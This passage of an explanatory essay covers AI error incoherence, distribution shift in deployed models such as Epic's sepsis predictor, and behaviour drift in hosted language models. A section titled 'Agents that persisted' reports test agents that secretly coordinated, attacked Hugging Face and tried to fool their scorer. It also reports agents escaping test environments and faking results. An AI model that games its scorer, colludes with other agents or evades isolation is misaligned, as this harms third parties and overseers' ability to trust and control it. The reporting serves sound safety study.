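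According to the LessWrong post, the paper's abstract selectively emphasizes the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of length their most robust finding.

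The researchers also trained small neural networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right target sooner than learning to reach it reliably. The networks used greedy decoding, so the variance must come from the 4,096 different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one problem. As the LessWrong post points out, a small network that misses the target fails from lack of ability, not because it is aiming at something else.

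A third piece of evidence is older and weaker. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the paper's co-authors, had five people rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence. Another six ranked them by how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. A reader commenting on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggested that cleverer things look less consistent because they act in a wider variety of settings.

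Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, as theory predicts. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. If the model that guesses evenly averaged ten guesses, its variance would fall from 0.75 to 0.075 and its error-incoherence to 0.09, but it would still be guessing. Agents often can't average several attempts, because they can't take back a payment or an email and try again.

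### How early mistakes persist

Hägele and colleagues didn't test why longer attempts have less consistent errors. They suggest that variance accumulates over many steps unless something corrects it. That can't be the whole explanation, because bias also accumulates, and faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a constant error of 0.1. After 10 steps, the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1, so variance makes up 91% of the error. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 and the squared bias is 10,000, so variance makes up only 9%. A more likely reason is that an early error changes what the model does next, so runs that begin almost alike end very differently.

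Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a similar problem in conversations. They split 600 complete instructions, such as maths problems and requests for computer code, into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and should change its answer to five afterwards.

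Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction did not by itself cause most of the drop.

Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less reliable. The score on a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models often answered too early, guessed the missing facts and then relied on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

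Setting the temperature to zero made GPT-4o much more consistent when it received complete instructions, cutting the gap between its best and worst runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. It helped much less in the piecemeal conversations, where a gap of around 30 points remained even when both the model and the simulated user ran at zero. Presumably the small rounding differences that remain at temperature zero occasionally changed an early reply, and the change grew over the rest of the conversation.

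Real conversations could go better or worse than these simulated ones. The simulation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so the model often had several chances, and the user always supplied all the necessary facts eventually. But many people would correct the model's wrong assumptions, and the simulated user didn't. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues on these grounds that the main problem is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, not a lack of ability. When a second component rewrote the user's messages to clarify their intention, models recovered much of the lost performance. The paper supports the original finding that scores fall, but explains it differently.

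Another possibility is that the model stops using information from early in the task. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a second LessWrong post, predicts that this accounts for most of the inconsistency in long tasks. It distinguishes this failure from never looking for the needed information and from choosing badly despite having it. The post suggests repeating the key facts just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, but it presents no data.

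Laban and Hayashi had already tried something similar on four of their tasks, where the simulated user restated every piece in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6, recovering about half the loss from the 93.0 it scored with complete instructions. Neglected information seems to be part of the problem. The earlier wrong answers, which are still in the context after the reminder, may explain much of the rest.

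### The prediction of industrial accidents

More capable models will take on longer tasks, and errors on longer tasks are less consistent. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown.

They make an exception for goals that training instils by mistake. A model that developers reward for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. The paper therefore divides bias into two parts: how far the model's behaviour departs from the training objective, and how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first part but not the second. The experiments provide little evidence about the second part,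 because their objectives, such as giving the right answer, were mostly what the developers wanted.

A more basic objection is that a consistent wrong answer isn't a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it may just have learned a false fact. The safety questions come closer to measuring goals, but they ask what a model would do instead of observing what it does. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that its developers didn't want. This is true only if the test gives the model a chance to bring about that outcome. A model that behaved well whenever it was tested would show only its ordinary mistakes.

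Variation between attempts can also hide consistency within each one. An agent that chose a different harmful plan every time and carried out each one competently would have high error-incoherence. Good strategies can even require randomness, as bluffing does in poker. Another author conceded in the comments that "coherence" had been a confusing word, and that the study hadn't examined whether errors within a single run are consistent. The researchers then revised the paper and their summary to refer to incoherence in errors.

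They still defend the inference. The author who made the revisions argued that a goal that changes between runs is less dangerous than one that every copy of a model shares. Another commenter added that a model that picks its goals at random would probably also switch goals during a long task, and so get less done. This is plausible, but neither the experiments nor the comments show how long a model can stick to a randomly picked goal.

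The two sides also disagree about what training will produce. The paper argues that systems which reliably optimise anything are extremely rare among all possible systems, so nobody should expect one to appear without considerable effort. The LessWrong post answers that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, and companies built them because they tried. AI companies are now trying hard to build agents that can complete long, difficult projects. The paper's author accepted the comparison, but replied that companies train models to make fewer errors overall, without particularly pushing the remaining errors towards either bias or variance.

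The experiments can't settle this, partly because they date from the summer of 2025, and the agents of 2026 can work for much longer and on harder problems.

### Agents that persisted

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the exercises' automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

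These agents stayed focused, unlike the distracted power plant operator. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, and others divided up the work further. Some ran experiments to help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

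The agents' behavior was also messy. They put a lot of work into evading a check that OpenAI had never implemented. Some crashed their own runs, and by the end of the period METR studied, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also quotes a case where one agent refused to take part after judging another agent's activity malicious.

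Error-incoherence would be a poor guide to this incident. If, for illustration, 700 out of 20,000 runs ended in the attack, and each run scored 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, the average score would be 0.035. The right score is 0, so the squared bias would be about 0.0012 and the total error 0.035. Variance would make up 96.5% of the error, even though hundreds of agents spent many hours on the same project. The agents also read one another's messages, so the runs weren't independent, and 700 agents with a common aim are weaker evidence of a shared disposition than 700 isolated runs that ended the same way.

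Hägele and colleagues could fairly reply that this was reward hacking, which they had said deserved relatively more attention. The agents were trying to get passing scores, which their training had presumably rewarded. But if reward hacking is an exception to the prediction, it may be a large one, because long tasks also give agents more time to look for ways to cheat.

One incident can't show how common such failures are. An agent that gets confused and gives up rarely prompts an investigation, so the known cases overrepresent persistent agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. That count doesn't measure what share of all failures were persistent, or how many ordinary failures went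 unrecorded. Even a small share of persistent failures could matter a great deal, because an agent with a persistent aim can keep trying until something works, while one that loses track of its task usually stops making progress.

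## When the world moves away from the training data

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes its weights and it answers every record exactly as it did on its first day. The cases it receives may stop resembling the ones it learned from, or the right answers may change. (Providers also alter models that are already in use, which is a separate cause of drift.)

### Three kinds of shift

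Let $x$ be the record of a case and $y$ its right answer. The training data are a sample from the joint distribution of the two, which can be factored in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how common each kind of record is, $P(y)$ is how common each answer is, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each answer given the record. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, distinguish three kinds of shift according to which of these changes:

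- Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A clinic that used to treat students starts treating pensioners, but somebody of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have pneumonia as before.
- Label shift is a change in $P(y)$. During an epidemic more patients have flu, although flu causes the same symptoms as ever.
- Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Small purchases of gift cards are nearly always honest until criminals start using them to test stolen card numbers.

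Real changes usually combine these types of shift, and the definitions overlap. When flu becomes more common, a cough is more likely to mean flu, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes too. Label shift is still a useful category if one also assumes that $P(x \mid y)$, the pattern of symptoms among people with flu, stays the same, because the effect of the shift is then easy to calculate.

Take a medical test that detects 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). These are the results for 1,000 people:

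| | 20% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people who test positive | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 69% | 15.5% |

The test is 90% accurate in both columns, but a doctor who learned to trust positive results in the first population would be wrong about five out of six positive results in the second. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because declaring everyone in the second population healthy would be 98% accurate.

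### Cues that stop working

Training adjusts a model $f$ to make its average error on $n$ past cases as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $L$ measures how wrong each answer is. Only past cases count towards this average. If a cue happened to reduce it, training will tend to make use of that cue, whether or not the cue has any lasting connection with the right answer. Researchers call such cues shortcuts.

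*The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order a blood test for lactate when they suspect sepsis, so a model can learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, and doctors order the test for 100 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis. A patient with an order then has a 40% chance of sepsis. If a new policy requires the test for everybody, that chance falls to 5%, even though the disease hasn't changed.

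A shortcut like this passes ordinary testing because the test records come from the same hospital under the same policy. At that stage, the order does help to identify patients with sepsis, so relying on it isn't a mistake.

Models can also make confident predictions about cases unlike anything in their training data. Suppose a model is trained on blood readings between 0 and 10 and learns to convert a reading $x$ into a probability of illness using the log-odds $x - 5$. A reading of 10 gives a probability of 99.3%. A reading of 30, perhaps from a new machine that uses different units, gives practically 100%, because the log-odds keep rising in a straight line even though the model has no data near 30.

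*Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) points out another cause, which applies when a model has several possible answers. The probabilities of the answers have to add up to 1, so if an unfamiliar input leads the model to rule out some of them, the probabilities of the rest go up, even if none of them fits.

### The Epic sepsis model

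Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the AUC of Epic's model was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. MedCity News (2021) reported this as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time, but AUC doesn't measure that. At the hospital's alert threshold,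 the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. In 1,000 stays, about 66 of them with sepsis, it would have flagged 22 of the sepsis cases and 159 other stays. About 80% of its classifications would therefore have been correct, but only 12% of its alerts.

It is unclear how much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures was due to distribution shift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, while the study used a clinical definition. A model can score worse on a new definition even if the patients are the same. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that another reason was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors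 prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on them may come too late to be useful. This is a shortcut like the lactate order.

The evidence of shift between hospitals is better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an overall AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

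The pandemic then changed which patients hospitals were treating. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives distribution shift as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Many of those patients were gravely ill, and a jump in alerts alone doesn't show whether a model is failing or working correctly during an emergency.

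Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. When Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37, so a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

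These figures count each hospital visit once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when counting visits, but only 0.62 when counting every prediction separately. Nurses and doctors deal with the separate alerts, and there were about 24 false ones for each true one. As of August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

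### How quickly accuracy falls

The sepsis studies mostly compare places. To measure the effect of time, researchers train a model on data up to a certain date and test it on later data.

The size of the loss varies widely. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. Wang and colleagues describe a much larger drop in a program that looks for security bugs in code. They use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real bugs the program finds with the share of its warnings that are right. A model trained on code from 2012–2014 scored above 0.8 on other code from those years and below 0.3 on later code. In an early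 example of one type of bug, a program released the same piece of memory twice within a few lines. In a 2023 example, this happened only when several processes ran at once.

Holzinger and Colletti compared different types of model on the same data. In one task, the models classified portraits of American high-school seniors, taken between 1905 and 2013, as male or female. The best convolutional networks, which analyse images by combining small local patterns, were about 93% accurate on unseen portraits from the period covered by their training data and 79% on later ones. A small network with no built-in assumptions about how pixels are arranged fell only from 69% to 62%.

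Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. It may still be the better choice, because 79% is much more useful than 62%. Its advantage disappeared over the longest gaps, where all the models did little better than chance. But only models with an early cut-off can be tested over very long gaps, and those were trained on the fewest portraits, so age isn't the only reason for their poor results.

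It is also uncertain which cues failed. The paper attributes the failure to changes in hairstyles, clothing and image quality. Yet its maps of the most influential pixels show that a convolutional network relied mainly on the eyes, and Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they didn't isolate the cues responsible. When sorting scientific papers into seven subjects, most models lost only about three AUC points (a perfect score is 100), whatever their type. All of them used a language model that had already learned the field's vocabulary, including terms from the later years, which probably helped.

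If accuracy falls in a regular way, it might be possible to predict what the next version of a model should look like. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea using news, scientific papers, satellite images and the same school portraits. They first showed the cost of doing nothing. A language model trained on news up to January 2012 and then left alone had a perplexity about 30% higher on later months than one updated monthly. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Facts that go out of date in a model's memory are a related problem.)

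They then tried to improve on the latest model without using any future data. One method averaged the weights of past versions. Another continued the most recent change in the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{future}} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at time $t$ and $\alpha$ is how far to go. No method consistently beat simply using the latest model. Even when Madaan and colleagues used future data to pick the best $\alpha$, it was often small and sometimes negative, which means that the best step was backwards. Shrinking all the latest weights slightly did help with news text but not with the other tasks. The models were small by current standards, with at most 770 million weights, but size wouldn't remove the basic difficulty that the next change need not resemble the last one.

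The remaining option is to keep retraining. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested how much that helps with payment fraud. He used an isolation forest, which learns without being told which transactions are fraudulent. It splits the transactions at random and flags those it separates from the rest after few splits, since fraud is often unusual. One model learned from the earliest 60% of the transactions and never changed. Four others each learned from one of the four later periods.

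The unchanged model's F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first of the later periods to 0.20 in the last. The retrained models scored 6% to 10% higher, but their scores fell by at least as large a proportion. The decline was 24% for the unchanged model and ranged from 24% to 30% across all the models.

The models' age doesn't explain all of this. Even the model trained on the last period did worse on that period than on the first, so the later frauds must have been harder for this method to find. F1 also tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer, and the fraud rate dropped from 4.3% to 3.1% before recovering to 3.8%. A different model, trained on labelled examples of fraud, showed no significant loss in any period. The isolation forest relies on fraud being unusual, and fraud may have become less unusual over time.

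### Detecting a shift

An operator can start by comparing old and new inputs, because this doesn't require knowing the right answers. For a single measurement, such as payment amount, the operator calculates the share of old data and the share of new data at or below each possible value. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 60% of old payments but only 45% of new ones were $50 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other amount, the statistic is 0.15.

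With a lot of data, trivial gaps become statistically significant. Ozechi compared 354,324 old transactions with batches of 59,054 new ones, and at those sizes a gap of 0.006 is significant at the usual 5% level. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 measurements had changed significantly in each period, yet the model trained on labelled fraud was as accurate as before. An operator who retrained after every significant change would retrain constantly, often for no benefit.

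Input monitoring can also miss a change. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* used it across several hospitals and found shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered certain blood tests, but none when two hospitals upgraded their test for heart damage. The upgrade may have been harmless, but confirming that would require checking the model's predictions against what happened to the patients.

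Once right answers arrive, an operator can track the error rate directly. A fresh significance test every day isn't suitable, because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would give at least one in 30 independent days 79% of the time. Sequential tests allow for repeated checking by using a stricter limit. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, mention several, including the Drift Detection Method. After $n$ cases with an error rate of $p_n$, it calculates the standard deviation

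$$s_n = \sqrt{\frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{n}}$$

and records the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point where $p_n + s_n$ was lowest. It raises an alarm when

$$p_n + s_n \geq p_{\min} + 3\,s_{\min}$$

Suppose a model has been wrong in 10% of its first 1,000 cases, its best record so far. Then $s_{\min}$ is 0.0095 and the alarm goes off at 0.128. If the true error rate now doubles to 20%, the running average reaches the limit after about 240 more cases. If the same change comes after 10,000 cases, it takes about 640, because the long good record dilutes the recent errors. ADWIN, another method Rahman and Tabassum mention, avoids this by comparing recent cases with older ones and discarding the older ones when the two groups differ.

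Any such test can be run only once the correct answers are known. A hospital may know within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay.

Monitoring the inputs can't fill this gap if the shift is pure concept drift. Imagine that $P(x)$ stays the same but the right answer to every yes-or-no case reverses overnight. An alarm that uses only the inputs receives data from the same distribution before and after the reversal, so it is equally likely to go off. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, its chance of detecting the reversal is also 5%. Monitoring the model's answers or confidence doesn't help either, because the model calculates both from the inputs.

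In practice, concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs. When criminals change their methods, for example, their transactions usually look different too. But a new sentencing law can change the correct sentence for a case without changing any facts in the case file.

With some labelled cases, one can test for concept drift separately. Ozechi trained a classifier to tell old transactions from new ones, first from the inputs alone and then with the fraud labels added. If the link between inputs and fraud had changed, the labels should have made the classifier more accurate. It was right about 68% to 70% of the time either way, so he found no evidence of concept drift. But the test would easily miss such drift, because only 3% to 4% of the transactions were fraudulent, and even a radical change in how fraud was committed could have affected only a small part of the data.

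### Reweighting old data

If only the mix of cases has changed, the old data are still correct but contain the wrong proportions. The remedy is to give each old case a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

This works because multiplying the old distribution by the weight turns it into the new one:

$$\sum_{x,y} P_{\text{old}}(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,w(x)\,L = \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{new}}(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,L$$

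The left side is an average that one can estimate from old labelled cases, and the right side is the expected error on new ones. In the courtroom example, the two types of case were equally common at first, and then nine in ten resembled case 1. The weights are therefore 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for case 1 and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for case 2. Applying them to the old noise variances of 40 and 8 gives a new average of (1.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 8) / 2 = 36.8. This calculation doesn't require any sentences handed down in the new cases.

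The same $P(y \mid x)$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the method assumes no concept drift. If concept drift has occurred, reweighting gives extra influence to old cases whose answers are now wrong.

It also needs old examples of every kind of case that now occurs. No weight can make up for a group that is missing from the old data, and a rare group causes trouble too. A useful approximation is that $n$ weighted cases contain about as much information as

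$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

unweighted ones. In the courtroom example, 1,000 old cases are worth about 610. If a group made up 1% of the old cases and makes up half of the new ones, its members get a weight of 50, and 1,000 old cases are worth about 40. Half of the total weight then rests on ten people.

For label shift, the weights are $P_{\text{new}}(y) / P_{\text{old}}(y)$ instead, assuming that $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. One can estimate the new share of ill people, $\pi$, without diagnosing anybody. With the 90% test, the share of positive results is $0.1 + 0.8\pi$. If 11.6% test positive, $\pi$ must be 2%, and a positive result has a 15.5% chance of being right.

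But the formula fails if a harmless new virus starts to trigger the test. If 2% of people are ill and about a quarter of the healthy ones now test positive, the overall positive rate is 26%. The formula then estimates that 20% are ill, ten times the true figure, and nothing in the test results would reveal the mistake. The nurses in Michigan faced a similar ambiguity.

Evidence from real records is also discouraging. The intensive-care researchers used a method designed to adapt a model to new inputs, training on data from 2008–2016 plus 1,500 recent unlabelled records. The resulting model missed about as many sepsis cases as one trained in the ordinary way on the older data alone.

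### Recalibration

Recalibration needs some recent cases with known outcomes, but far fewer than retraining. The model stays the same, and the operator corrects the probabilities it gives. If 30% of the loans with a predicted default risk of 20% have recently defaulted, the software changes a prediction of 20% to 30%. The usual methods preserve the ranking, so a borrower with a higher predicted risk than another never ends up with a lower one.

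Rahman and Tabassum simulated this with 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and applied it to loans from each year from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates.

| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 |

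Recalibration made the probabilities nearly as accurate as retraining did, but it didn't and couldn't help to tell good borrowers from bad ones. It might be enough for a bank that only wants to know its total losses, but not for one that has to choose between applicants.

Rahman and Tabassum also tested a policy of retraining or recalibrating the model only when the inputs or the error measures passed certain limits. One retraining and two recalibrations gave an AUC of 0.641, so the bank would have kept more than half the benefit of retraining nine times. But they chose the limits using the same years they scored the policy on, so a bank that set its limits in advance would probably do worse. In the simulation, the lender also knows the final outcomes of each year's loans by the start of the next year, although some borrowers default later than that.

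### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

Another possibility is to let the model answer only when a case looks familiar. Wang and colleagues built Prom, a tool that does this for models that analyse computer code. It sets aside some of the training data as a calibration set and measures how strange each example is to the model. For a new input, it finds similar calibration examples and checks how many are at least as strange as the input. If hardly any are, it warns the user not to rely on the answer. Prom makes this decision by taking a vote across several measures of strangeness.

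In tests with 13 models, Prom flagged an average of 96% of wrong answers and less than 14% of right ones. As with the medical test, how likely a flag is to be correct depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, Prom would flag 96 of them and up to 126 right answers, so more than half the flags could be false. If it makes 500 mistakes, Prom would flag 480 of them and at most 70 right answers, but somebody would have to deal with up to 550 flagged cases instead of up to 222.

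These results also come from the team that developed the tool, and they involve shifts that changed the inputs. Under pure concept drift, the inputs still look familiar, so a familiarity check has no basis for flagging them, and the model keeps giving outdated answers with full confidence.

### Retraining, and outcomes the model has influenced

Abstaining can at least show which cases people should label. Wang and colleagues found that labelling at most 5% of the flagged cases and retraining on them restored the models' performance to about its original level. Retraining is the most general response to drift because it can correct any of the three kinds if the new data contain the new right answers. The operator still has to decide how much old data to keep.

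Suppose that the right sentence for an offence falls by one month every year, and that a model predicts the average sentence from the last $m$ years. Those sentences are on average $(m+1)/2$ years old, so the model's bias is $(m+1)/2$ months. If the judges are right on average, hand down four such sentences a year, and have the noise variance of 24 from the courtroom example, the variance of the model's prediction is $24/(4m)$. The mean squared error is

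$$\left(\frac{m+1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{6}{m}$$

which is 7 with one year of data, 5.25 with two, 6 with three and about 31 with ten. Using more data eventually makes the model worse. With 400 sentences a year instead of four, a single year would be best. Nobody knows the speed of the drift in advance, so a real operator has to guess the right window or try out several on past data. Every retraining also carries the risk of arbitrary changes in individual decisions, since equally accurate models can disagree.

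A more serious problem arises when the model has affected the outcomes it now learns from. Suppose 100 patients have a certain pattern of symptoms, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model raises an alert for all 100, and early treatment prevents 30 of the 40 cases. The records now show sepsis in only 10 of the 100 patients, so the model looks inaccurate because its alerts led to treatment that prevented the other cases. A model retrained on these records will rate the pattern as low-risk and stop raising alerts, and 40 of the next 100 such patients will develop sepsis. Training language models on text that other models wrote causes a similar problem.

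Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In Wong and colleagues' test of the new Epic model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look right. As reassurance, the researchers report that sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals introduced the new version, and that the hospitals had already been acting on alerts from the old one. But the rate could have stayed the same even if different patients received the diagnosis, and the old alerts could also have influenced doctors.

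Lenders have a version of this problem because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. If a bank's model wrongly rejects everyone in a certain line of work, the bank will get no new repayment records from that group to correct the error, however often it retrains the model. The model may even appear to improve, because the bank can measure its accuracy only on the people it accepted.

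The cleanest solution is to keep some outcomes free of the model's influence. A bank can approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject, and accept the losses to get the information. Hospitals can run a model silently before they use it, recording its scores without showing them to anybody. That is harder once staff depend on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the hospitals needed one switched on for patient care.

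## Hosted models whose behaviour changes from month to month

Most companies that use a language model send requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic through an application programming interface (API) and name the model they want. Behaviour drift occurs when the provider changes what runs under that name, so the same request may get a different answer next month even if nothing in the world has changed.

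### The dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, believed that it had got worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm this. They compared the March and June versions on several tasks, including saying whether a number is prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

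All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, though neither could tell primes from composites. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, and the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, both versions of GPT-4 were guessing, and only the usual guess had changed.

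They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the first stage of training, which takes months and costs too much to repeat. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so providers do it regularly, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. A test that uses one fixed prompt measures only behaviour. If the score drops, the model may have lost the capability, or it may still have the capability but no longer use it in response to that prompt.

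Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers in a revised version, and GPT-4's accuracy became 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score roughly the June figure, but not the March one. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and his co-authors drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Somebody who called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%, so the revised result doesn't prove that GPT-4 could once test for primes.

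The June version no longer wrote out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it step by step. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. That instruction had raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in March but made almost no difference in June. These scores don't show whether a different prompt would have restored the reasoning.

In the programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June answers passed. The June version wrote better code, but a company that fed its answers straight into other software would have seen far more failures. On a medical exam, accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12% of the answers changed.

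The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so it doesn't show a model changing under a fixed name. A developer who requested the March version by its date would still have received it.

### What can change behind a name

Some model names are aliases, which point to whatever version the provider currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name DeepSeek has kept since May 2024 while pointing it to several successive versions of its model. A provider may also compress a model through quantization, which stores its weights with fewer digits. This makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes the scores it gives to tokens.

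Providers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The provider decides which server or model handles a request (routing), how long the model may reason before it answers, and which safety filters apply. It also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text. Three times in 2025, altered system prompts changed how Grok, xAI's model, behaved on the social network X. The company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In long sessions, software also controls how much of the earlier conversation goes back to the model, which has no other record of it.

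### Three faults in the servers

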